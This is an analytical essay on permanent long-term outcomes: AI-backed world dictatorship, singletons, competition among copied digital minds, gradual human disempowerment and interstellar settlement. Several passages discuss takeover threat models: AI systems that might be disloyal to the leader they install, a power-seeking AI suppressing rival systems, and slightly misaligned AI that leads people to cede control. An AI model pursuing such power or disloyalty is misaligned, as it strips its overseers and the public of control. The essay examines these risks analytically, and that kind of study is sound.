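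A dictator could prevent himself from later liberalizing the regime by ordering his AI systems to ignore any such command, but he would then no longer be fully in charge. The ideology would persist rather than his personal control, and its survival would depend on whether AI systems can keep the same aims indefinitely. That assumption is the weakest part of the technical case for lasting institutions.

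The machines might not be loyal to the ruler. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to check it, because most people would oppose the coup. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that if AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the orders, this would be good evidence of their loyalty. Another replies that disloyal systems might keep a human leader for as long as he was useful. A hacker or an ambitious engineer could also redirect the systems. Any of these would remove the ruler, and a hacker would probably discard the ideology too, but the subjects would still live under a power they could not resist.

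It is less clear how much ignorance would threaten a world totalitarian regime. In a totalitarian state, people are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Caplan gives this as one reason why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI could give a ruler better information than frightened officials do, unless he trained it to tell him what he wanted to hear. A ruler with no foreign enemies would also be less likely to fall because of his mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people, and he remained in power until his death 14 years after it ended. The mistakes most likely to destroy a world regime, such as a mishandled pandemic or a failed attempt to control the climate, would also destroy nearly everything else, so they would lead to collapse or extinction rather than freedom.

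Economic weakness is less dangerous without a rival to exploit it, and a regime that had halted technological progress would not need growth. It would still need power stations, chip factories and working robots. Totalitarian governments can be good at maintaining a few priorities while everything else decays. Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, developed nuclear weapons remarkably quickly. If the regime became too poor to police every region, some might break away. The new states could also be dictatorships, but there would again be an outside world in which one country might become free and prosperous. Caplan thinks this is what a world regime most needs to avoid.

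Dictatorship as a form of rule could last much longer than any one dictator or creed, since many of these events merely replace one ruler with another. It would be a closed class, with no way out, only if no change of ruler ever led to freedom. If a world regime changed hands once every 500 years on average, and one change in a hundred brought free government, the dictatorship would last about 50,000 years on average. That is ten times as long as recorded history but a small fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable. The free government that followed might not last either, because it would inherit the dictatorship's machines.

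## A single world decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) takes the term "singleton" from set theory to describe an order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship and a free world government could both be singletons, since neither would have a rival, though they would differ in almost every other way.

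### What counts as a singleton

A world government is a singleton only if it can overrule everyone else. The United Nations cannot, since it has no power to tax, borrows its troops from member states, and lets any of five countries veto a Security Council resolution. Even a powerful government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

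An agency counts as a single world decision-maker because of what it could prevent, however rarely it intervenes. A dominant AI would qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans, even if it didn't run people's lives. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and does little else, so people hardly notice it from day to day.

A shared moral code could also qualify, even without a ruler. If a code tells its followers to favour each other, then once enough people obey it and can detect cheats, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole society towards its goals. Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the requirement more loosely, as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. A code that forbade only murder and theft would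 not be enough, because people could obey it and still start an arms race.

A treaty that binds every power on only a few matters is the hardest case to classify. An ordinary treaty does not create a singleton, because its members can withdraw. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a stronger kind, in which two countries make all their military and law-enforcement AI loyal to the treaty and each can verify that the other has done so. Neither could then break the treaty, and neither would need to dominate the other. But they would still set their own taxes, and might compete ruinously over something the treaty did not cover. The treaty would create a singleton only if its enforcers could act against anything that threatened it. That power would be hard to limit, since a new weapon, an economic collapse or a hostile ideology could threaten a treaty on almost any subject.

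A singleton can be good or bad, because the concept specifies only who decides. Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each power does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. It could, for example, stop an arms race or a scramble for resources in space. But Bostrom points out that a bad singleton, like Caplan's world regime, would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers.

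### Will one form?

The singleton hypothesis states that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom considered it more likely true than not. The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a singleton that formed in ten thousand years and fell apart a decade later would make it true.

One of his arguments is that people have organized themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, and that this trend points towards a single world order. But large states have also broken up. By Kemp's count, the biggest empires lasted only about half as long as states in general. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires dissolved. International bodies multiplied over the same period and added a level of organization above states,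 but most of them depend on their members' consent and cannot command them.

A trend towards fewer powers could stop at two or three. States have often united against a common enemy, but the last few powers would have no outside enemy to unite against unless they encountered aliens. Each would also give up far more by merging than a small country does by joining a federation.

Bostrom mentions technologies that could help a singleton form or last, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI. He adds that cryptography might make strong central control harder. Most of these tools would be just as useful to a government that ruled only part of the world. If every major power used them to suppress dissent at home, the result might be several very durable states instead of one. These technologies are therefore better evidence that a singleton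 could last than that one will form.

Another argument is that the world needs a singleton to solve its coordination problems, and that support for one will grow as those problems get worse. A catastrophe could speed this up, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But creating a singleton is itself a coordination problem. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Both the United States and the Soviet Union saw the danger, but neither would trust its safety to a body the other might control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected other countries to outvote it.

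A decisive lead by one AI project would remove the need for agreement. *The polarity problem* considers an AI that seeks power and would use it to stop other AI systems from becoming equally powerful. The outcome might then depend on how quickly this AI gains power compared with how far behind the next one is. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. MacAskill thinks self-improving AI could soon make even a small lead decisive.

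AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the usual objection that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. According to this objection, ideas spread through trade and theft, rivals stay close behind, and coalitions form against whoever is in front. Coalitions are less reliable than this suggests, since the second to tenth strongest countries could usually overpower the strongest if they joined forces, but they rarely do.

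Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quantified the objection in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). If a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still command fewer resources than the world's armed forces. At ten thousand times, it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a team's assets than the reverse. He accepted that a very fast and unexpected change could produce a decisive advantage, for instance if AI research suddenly became worth more than everything else.

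The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. One participant in the same discussion suggests that the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another replies that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have survived losing a few cities. The United States did not try, so neither claim was tested. A project with a decisive lead might also hold back, or wait until its rivals had caught up.

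In 2026, several companies in more than one country control advanced AI, and none can overrule the others. This shows that nobody has a decisive lead now, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because the argument concerns what happens once AI greatly accelerates its own development.

The lead might also come from control of space. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this to lock rivals out of space. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, space could supply perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and a country or company that took it could outgrow the others without fighting them. But harvesting that energy would take far more than launching most of the world's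 satellites, and rivals would have time to respond.

### Keeping power

Even if the singleton hypothesis is correct, a singleton need not be permanent. Suppose the world takes 1,000 years on average to form a singleton, which lasts 10,000 years on average before it falls, and the process repeats. A singleton would then rule about 91% of the time.

Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), explains his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton here is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and a wise one is also patient and alert to existential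 risks.

The threshold appears to be low. Present human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. This is plausible because an agency with no opponents can spend ten thousand years on a problem that a hurried one would have to solve in ten. But the definition assumes that the singleton is patient and united. On this account, humanity lacks both qualities, and they are the most likely to fail over such a long period. The low threshold is therefore a reason to think that a singleton would not fail through lack of ability, but it gives no reason to expect the singleton to stay united.

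If a faction captures a singleton's central agency, the world still has one decision-maker, but with different aims. The singleton ends if a faction breaks away and can defend itself, because the world then has two decision-makers. A civilization could therefore go through any number of coups without leaving the singleton state, which would be a closed class containing both excellent and terrible governments.

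A singleton could also end itself. A world republic might vote to divide into independent nations, or a dictator might order free elections. To rule this out, the singleton's aims would have to include its own continuation, and some mechanism would have to keep those aims from drifting, such as regularly comparing copies of an AI.

Distance would also make rebellions hard to suppress. The planet Gliese 581 d, if it exists, is about 20 light-years away. If its settlers rebelled, Earth would learn of it 20 years later, and a fleet travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 years to arrive. The rebels would have a century to prepare, and rebels in a colony 50,000 light-years away would have 250,000 years.

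A singleton could send agents that already knew what to do instead of sending orders. MacAskill describes small spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light and carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots. On arrival they would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send such craft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

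Agents with the same fixed aims might still form a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, even if they rarely communicated. If they obey later instructions, anyone who captures the transmitter at home can redirect all of them, but if they ignore later instructions, nobody can correct a mistake in the original ones. The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of contact, so a singleton that had spread that far would become several singletons even if no agent rebelled.

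### Would settling space divide humanity?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark skies* (2020) that a species living on many planets would probably fall into an anarchy of independent worlds, highly prone to total war. People who can redirect asteroids for mining or protection can also aim them at Earth. He recommends giving up large-scale settlement and using space for arms control and Earth's security. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* reports that he also worries that people on Earth could not stop a distant colony from building dangerous AI.

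Émile Torres, a philosopher inspired by Deudney's work, made a related argument in Nautilus in 2018. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, modify their bodies and minds, and develop their own ideologies, until they could no longer understand or trust one another. Each world would arm itself for defence, and the others would take this as preparation for an attack. On Earth, a government can stop this kind of escalation by holding a monopoly on force. Torres argued that a government spanning light-years would respond too slowly to do so, like a police force that takes three weeks to answer a call. Deterrence would also fail, because the victim of an attack might not be able to tell which of billions of species had launched it.

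*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) argues that Torres may have shown that nobody could guarantee peace among the stars, but that this is much weaker than showing that war is likely. Isolated colonies would have little to fight over, because they would not share resources and would have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away were doing.

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats very different distances alike. Delays within the solar system are minutes or hours. He claims that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. This comparison is generous, since messages usually crossed the Roman Empire in weeks or months. The delays have some of the effects that Torres describes only on the scale of the whole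 galaxy and beyond. Ćirković also thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An attacker would have to cross interstellar space to reach people who could destroy whatever the attacker wanted, while billions of undefended stars lay elsewhere.

These replies answer the prediction of war well, but they do not show that a singleton could survive. Colonies that ignore one another are at peace but not united. If Ćirković is right about defence, nobody could conquer a colony, so nobody could govern it against its will. A singleton could then keep control of its colonies only by making sure that everyone who settled or was born there remained loyal.

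Deudney also expects danger from space to push the Earth towards a strongly hierarchical world government, which might turn totalitarian. Al Globus, an advocate of space settlement, replies in the Space Review article *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. They are hard to aim and easy to track, and a particular target may not come within range for centuries. He adds that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and other totalitarian states did not face notably greater threats than countries that stayed free. The historical comparison is a better answer to the claim that a frightened world government would become totalitarian than to the claim that fear would help create one. A government of the Earth that faced independent colonies would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

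A singleton that wanted to last might therefore forbid settlement. One reviewer, in *Dark Skies* (2023), finds little support in Deudney's book for the prediction that restraint would produce better results. Ćirković makes the more serious objection that if diversity leads to war, it does so on Earth too, where enemies are within easy reach, and that technology will make people on Earth more diverse whether or not anyone leaves. An authority that took the argument seriously would have to suppress differences everywhere, and it would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to rule the world.

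### The benevolent case

A good singleton needs good aims at the start, and how it forms affects its chances of having them. MacAskill warns that people who fight their way to global power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A singleton formed by agreement would probably represent more people, but each power whose consent was needed might insist on protecting its own privileges.

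Even well-meaning founders would make mistakes, so a good singleton also needs a way to change its aims. And it needs protection against capture, because anyone who controlled it would control everything. These requirements conflict because any procedure that lets people correct its aims can also be used to corrupt them.

Suppose the founders have built in a serious moral error. In each century, to use invented numbers, reformers have a 5% chance of correcting it through the singleton's amendment procedure, and a hostile group has a 0.5% chance of using the same procedure to take over permanently. The chance that the correction comes first is 5/5.5, or about 91%. But if the procedure remains in place afterward, the takeover still comes, after another 20,000 years on average. Making all amendments half as likely would halve both chances, so the 91% would stay the same and both events would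 take twice as long on average. Abolishing the procedure after the correction would prevent the takeover, but only someone certain that no other errors remained could safely do it.

The founders would need safeguards that hinder capture more than they hinder correction. They could require every major change to pass two votes a century apart. This would prevent a brief panic or a charismatic leader from forcing a change, but it would also leave an urgent mistake in place for a hundred years. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. People could then compare different ways of living, and dissenters would have somewhere to go. But the more independence a region has, the more easily it can secede.

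No safeguard can reliably distinguish correction from capture, because the people involved may disagree about which is which. Suppose the founders permitted animal farming and a later majority wants to outlaw it. Some will call this moral progress, and others will say that a sect has taken over. People can use rules to check whether the votes were fair, but not whether the majority is right, and they have no outside society in which to see how the alternative turned out.

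The permanent feature could be the agency, its values, or its rule for revising them. If only the agency is permanent, the world always has one decision-maker, which may be kind in one millennium and monstrous in another. If the values are permanent, officials and institutions can change as long as they serve the same ends, but any error in those ends is also permanent.

A permanent rule for revision looks like the best compromise. MacAskill says the values that might persist include those that "contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change". A civilization with such values would be in a closed class of every condition that the recipe allows it to reach. How good that class is depends on the recipe, which may contain mistakes. People can correct those mistakes only if they can amend the recipe, but then they may eventually remove whatever kept the class closed.

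National constitutions face a small version of this problem. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity, but under its last article the whole document lapses when the German people freely adopt a new one. A similar article would give a singleton's members a way out whenever they wished.

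## Permanent competition among digital minds

If no singleton forms, several powers might compete indefinitely with no authority above them. Such a multipolar world need not be harsh. Ours is multipolar, and average incomes have risen for two centuries. Competition could become much more severe among digital minds, which run as software, because anyone with a mind's file and enough hardware can make another worker.

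### Why copying revives Malthus

Malthus argued that higher wages could not last, because workers would raise more surviving children, who would then compete for work. Incomes have nonetheless risen for two centuries. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, attributes this partly to the fact that many people want fewer children than they could support, and that a child takes about 15 years to mature. Both of these conditions may change. A digital mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be a trained adult.

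*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) works out the economics of "uploads", software models of particular human brains. Its example is a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies and receives an offer to pay for one. She accepts if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to start with a loan for its own hardware. Most uploads might refuse such offers. But if a few lawyers accept, and there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up, they go on copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large part of the profession may end up as copies of one person.

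A simple production function shows where this process stops. Suppose that

Y = A R^a L^(1−a),

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, R is a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy, and L is the number of working minds. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the owners of R. In a competitive market, the wage w equals what one more mind adds to output:

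w = (1 − a)A(R/L)^a.

Each new mind leaves less of R for the others to work with, so the wage falls as L grows. Let c be the cost of running one mind. While w is above c, somebody can profit by making another copy. If w falls below c, some minds cannot pay for their hardware and stop running. The population therefore settles where w = c, which gives

L = R[(1 − a)A/c]^(1/a).

If a is 1/2, this becomes L = R(A/2c)^2, so doubling A quadruples the population and leaves the wage at c. The table uses invented numbers, with R at 100 and c at 1.

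| | A | Minds | Output | Wage | Income of resource owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Technology doubles | 40 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Copying catches up | 40 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 1 | 40,000 |

The workers lose their gain once enough new copies exist, while the owners of R end up with four times their original income. Cheaper computers would not help the workers either, because halving c would also quadruple the population and halve the wage.

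This result depends on the fixed resource. If minds needed nothing scarce, a would be zero, and extra workers would not lower the wage. The wage does not have to mean misery, since c includes any rest or comfort that improves work by at least as much as it costs. Hanson expects uploads to give up only the "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity. He does not expect them to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would lose out to one that invested more wisely.

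Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, notes that Hanson gives his forecast less than a one in a thousand chance of being completely accurate. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), accepted the technology for the sake of argument but complained that Hanson's reasoning from it was not very rigorous.

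The book's premise is also dated. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers typically thought their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the first minds to compete in this way may be AI systems. The wage equation applies to them too, although an AI's owner might collect its wage, and an AI need not start with human values.

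### What competition does to the minds

As wages fall, the uploads who keep copying themselves are capable people who value life even when it is hard, so Hanson expects the values of a few unusual individuals to become dominant. Investors would speed this up by lending to candidates with the most extreme and pliable values. Attitudes to death would also change, because an upload that regarded the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party could take profitable risks that others refused. Children would be a poor investment, because copying an adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

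Bostrom describes two scenarios for how far selection of this kind could go. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most competitive minds do nothing but repetitive drudgery, and humor, games, art and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads buy arithmetic, language and eventually even decision-making from specialized modules, and these more efficient uploads displace those that keep doing such things themselves. The result could be an advanced economy with no conscious being left to enjoy it, which Bostrom compares in *Superintelligence* to a Disneyland without children.

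If copying is fast, even a small disadvantage can soon make a trait rare. Suppose 99% of minds enjoy play, and their lineages grow 1% more slowly in each round of copying than lineages that only work. The two kinds are equally common after about 460 rounds, and after about 910 the playful minds make up 1% of the population. At one round a week, the whole change takes less than 18 years. With human generations of 25 years, it would take about 23,000.

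Play might survive because it advertises something useful. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, and art or wit may similarly show off a capable mind. Bostrom doubts that their use as signals would preserve such activities. Many of these displays attract mates, which minds that copy themselves do not need. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, just as a bank now checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging their wealth by their watch. Any displays that did survive might also have no more value than gang violence.

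Consciousness is harder to assess. Competition cannot remove it if it comes with every efficient way of thinking, but probably will if it is unnecessary and uses a lot of resources. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen, and he says there is no strong reason to think that evolution does or does not lead to such outcomes by default.

### Would such lives be worth living?

Hanson does not regard the low-wage world as a tragedy. An upload makes a copy only if it thinks the copy's life would be worth living, so a large, poor population shows that its members prefer many poorer copies to one rich one. Parents make a similar choice when they spend on children instead of leisure.

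Copying an upload is in one way easier to justify than having a child, because the copy begins with the same mind that made the decision, whereas a child has no say in its own creation. But the copy then lives a different life, and may come to regret a decision whose consequences the original never has to bear. Also, if the economy selects for minds that endorse almost any existence, their endorsement is poor evidence that the existence is good. Some copies would have no choice at all. Hanson himself warns that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

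His defence fails if the workers are not conscious, because then there is nobody whose life could be worth living. It is most convincing while the population still resembles the people who first agreed to be copied, but the selection he describes would steadily make it less like them.

### Copies that act as one

The competitors might be groups instead of individuals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and then delete it. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Workers who cared mainly about their own survival would resist being deleted, but members of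 a superorganism would accept it. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. The parts of one brain share their aims more fully than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may become impossible to merge again, while a group that keeps resetting its members to one standard version loses what they have learned. Hanson thinks contracts could achieve most of the gains of shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will stop running when it can no longer earn enough to cover its running costs.

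His examples come from organisms and organizations that could not restore their members from a saved file, and Shulman's argument relies on that ability. But resetting does have the drawback he describes, which would be greatest in work that requires long experience. If copies can stay loyal in any number, one group may eventually absorb or defeat the rest, but competition could continue for much longer if loyalty fails beyond the size of a large firm.

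### Four ways out

Competition pulls wages towards c from any higher level, so the low-wage equilibrium is an attractor. It is absorbing only if nobody can ever remove the conditions that produce it.

The most direct way out of this competition is an agreement to limit copying. Suppose two countries each have the resources and technology in the table's first row. One allows free copying and ends up with 10,000 minds. The other stops at 2,500, which raises the wage there to 2. Its output is 10,000, half that of its rival. After covering the running costs of its minds, it has 7,500 left, while the rival has 10,000. If the better-paid minds spend their extra income on leisure, only 5,000 remains for research, weapons and growth.

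A country that limits copying when others do not puts itself at risk. Shulman expects other nations either to abandon their rules or to fall under the influence of the nation with the fewest rules. Bostrom adds that they might abandon their rules before losing any ground, because they could foresee losing it. Hanson thinks that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading, and that even a world government might miss secret copying.

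A treaty would have to cover every serious competitor and let each inspect the others. Shulman suggests inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The teams could send only short public messages, and regular resets to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. The parties would still have to agree on quotas. A quota based on current population would reward whoever copied fastest before signing, and one based on resources would favour whoever already owned the most. The leading power would have the least reason to accept either.

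A tax on copies would not raise workers' incomes as a limit would. Hanson prefers taxing copies to banning them, so that the proceeds can compensate people who lose their wages. In the example, a tax of 1 per mind would also reduce the population to 2,500, but each mind would still keep only 1. If the government shared the proceeds equally among all minds, every new copy would qualify for a payment, and copying would resume.

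People who own resources and do not copy themselves have a different way out, because their income grows with the economy while their numbers stay the same. Hanson writes that they could stop working "yet get richer and richer", although their descendants would be a shrinking part of the population. The workers' wage stays at c. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers collapsed when engines took over their work, but points out that humans, unlike horses, can own capital.

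The owners have to keep their property for as long as the competition lasts, and Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market would protect them and their way of life. More productive minds might rob them, by force or by influencing legislation. The owners or their heirs might come to value growth above everything else. And even if many people wanted a leisured population to survive, each might leave others to support it. A law that secured existing property would not stop competitors from claiming everything that nobody yet owned.

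Growth can raise wages for a time if it outpaces copying. If a is 1/2, technology that improves by 10% a year raises the wage unless the number of workers grows by more than 21% a year. Humans cannot multiply that fast, but uploads might double their numbers in days. Bostrom calculates that even expansion at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, so new territory would not keep up either. Between the hundredth year of expansion and the ten-thousandth, the volume within reach would grow a millionfold, while a population that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of more than 10^29.

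Finally, one competitor could win and become a singleton. It could then limit copying without fear of falling behind, although a victor that cared only about output might leave wages unchanged. Bostrom describes a gentler version in which minds use technology to bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some minds that value leisure might then bargain for protection by joining the winning side before the war ended.

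None of these exits is reliable, and even a temporary low-wage equilibrium could seem to last forever to those inside it. Hanson describes uploads in bodies 7 millimetres tall whose minds run about 260 times as fast as human ones, so they would experience a decade of competition as 2,600 years. He expects the upload era to end when people build competitive AI or learn to redesign minds substantially. The wage equation would still apply to whatever minds came next, as long as others could copy them cheaply.

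### Deterrence and division

Powers that cannot defeat one another might settle into a lasting balance, but Shulman argues that nuclear deterrence would weaken if leaders and citizens had copies, because it relies partly on their fear of death. In his example, a surprise attack destroys the enemy completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism whose population could double every month would replace its losses in a little over three months.

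The example assumes that the survivors still have factories, energy and saved minds. An enemy able to destroy these could still deter an attack. Copying also helps the defender, who could hide backups in many places and make complete destruction very unlikely. Hanson thinks uploading by itself has no clear effect on the balance between attack and defence. Even if that balance were stable, economic competition would continue, because each side would have to match the other's growth to keep its deterrent credible.

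A negotiated division of resources could remove some of that pressure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers whether people with different aims could still reach a very good future. It accepts that only a narrow range of futures may achieve most of the possible value, but argues that they need not be unlikely, because people can aim for them. Similarly, few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

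Compromise is easiest between groups that want different things. If one group wants to preserve the Earth and another wants to run as many minds as possible elsewhere, each can have nearly everything it wants. A group that is satisfied with a small share can also let others have the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that such trades become much less likely when several groups value every additional unit of resources as much as the last. If two of them want the same resources for incompatible purposes, one can gain only what the other loses. The paper also warns of threats, in which a group commits itself to creating something others hate unless they meet its demands. If even some of these threats are carried out, the future could be worse than an empty one.

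A division is most likely to last if defenders have the advantage, because a power can then limit copying at home and ignore a rival that grows faster. Otherwise, the faster-growing power can eventually demand a new division. The parties could agree to punish any violator together, but a stable alliance that could always do so would be a singleton. Each power would also have to control copying within its own borders.

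### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could enter a world of competing machines without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Voters and consumers influence these institutions deliberately, but the institutions' dependence on people also shapes them without anyone planning it. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies need living followers. If AI can fill these roles, the institutions can prosper while people do badly.

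Competition could produce this outcome without any AI system planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a government that relies on human officers may fall behind its rivals. States with large oil revenues already depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. Losses in one area can weaken people's defences in another. If a government supports unemployed citizens with taxes on AI companies, for example, those citizens depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

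Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land and energy because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. The wage equation shows how absolute disempowerment might happen. If a digital worker costs 1 to run and a human costs 50 to feed and house, a market wage near 1 leaves the human dependent on property, charity or public support.

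Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that human owners benefit under the same equation. If copying drives AI wages down to running costs, AI systems cannot accumulate much wealth, and most of the surplus goes to whoever owns the resources. Governments could also tax AI income and give the money to people. He therefore thinks power is much more likely to become concentrated among a few humans than to be lost by all of them. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. If developers align AI with human intentions, he guesses that all humans losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

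Ownership is a good answer to the purely economic argument. But it protects people only while courts and police enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the state as well. Davidson also describes a scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. Many companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AI, and customers adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. People who object use less AI and gradually fall behind. This could happen without a seizure of power, but only if the misalignment persisted for years while very capable systems worked on correcting it.

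*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people hand over decisions. The researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings might explain this.

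Users approved of these conversations more often than average. This supports one step in the argument, since a company that trains its systems to please users may also be training them to take over users' decisions. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether people were losing control of institutions, which they describe as a more permanent and structural problem.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organize, strike, vote for restrictions or start a serious conflict long before AI could make them powerless. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. A smooth, unopposed decline is therefore implausible, but resistance could fail or come too late.

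*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they have no realistic means of ever regaining influence. A population that no longer runs its economy could still regain influence with the help of soldiers and police officers, unless machines had replaced those forces too, as in an AI-enabled coup.

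## Expansion across space

Either a singleton or competing powers in control of Earth might settle other stars. An expanding maturity is a technologically advanced civilization that spreads to many star systems. Among end states with surviving inhabitants, it has the strongest case for being permanent, because settlements that are far apart seldom fail together and the survivors can replace those that fail.

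### Why many settlements outlast one

Suppose that each settlement founds new ones at an average rate b and fails at an average rate d, and that what happens to one settlement has no effect on the others. Let q be the chance that a settlement and all its descendants eventually die out. The first event in its history is either its own failure, with probability d/(b + d), or the founding of a second settlement, with probability b/(b + d). After a founding there are two independent lines, and both die out with probability q². This gives

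q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q².

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is no greater than d, a settlement's line is certain to die out. If b is greater than d, the chance is d/b, and the chance that the lines of n settlements all die out is (d/b)^n. When b is twice d, that chance is about one in 1,000 for ten settlements and about one in a million for twenty. As settlements multiply, the risk of losing them all falls fast enough to satisfy the finite-sum condition.

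The formula assumes that settlers never run out of new places. If there is room for only 100 settlements and b is still twice d, extinction is eventually certain, but it takes on average more than 10^28 times as long as a single settlement lasts, so the stars would burn out first.

A hazard that strikes every settlement at once is a much bigger problem. If its chance of striking is a constant 0.01% per century, the civilization has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten million, whether it has ten settlements or ten billion. The guarantee holds only if the shared hazard declines quickly enough.

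Most natural disasters are too local to affect every settlement. The more likely shared hazards are a hostile power that spreads along the same routes as the settlers, a flaw in software that every settlement inherited, and the decay of empty space that some physicists have speculated about.

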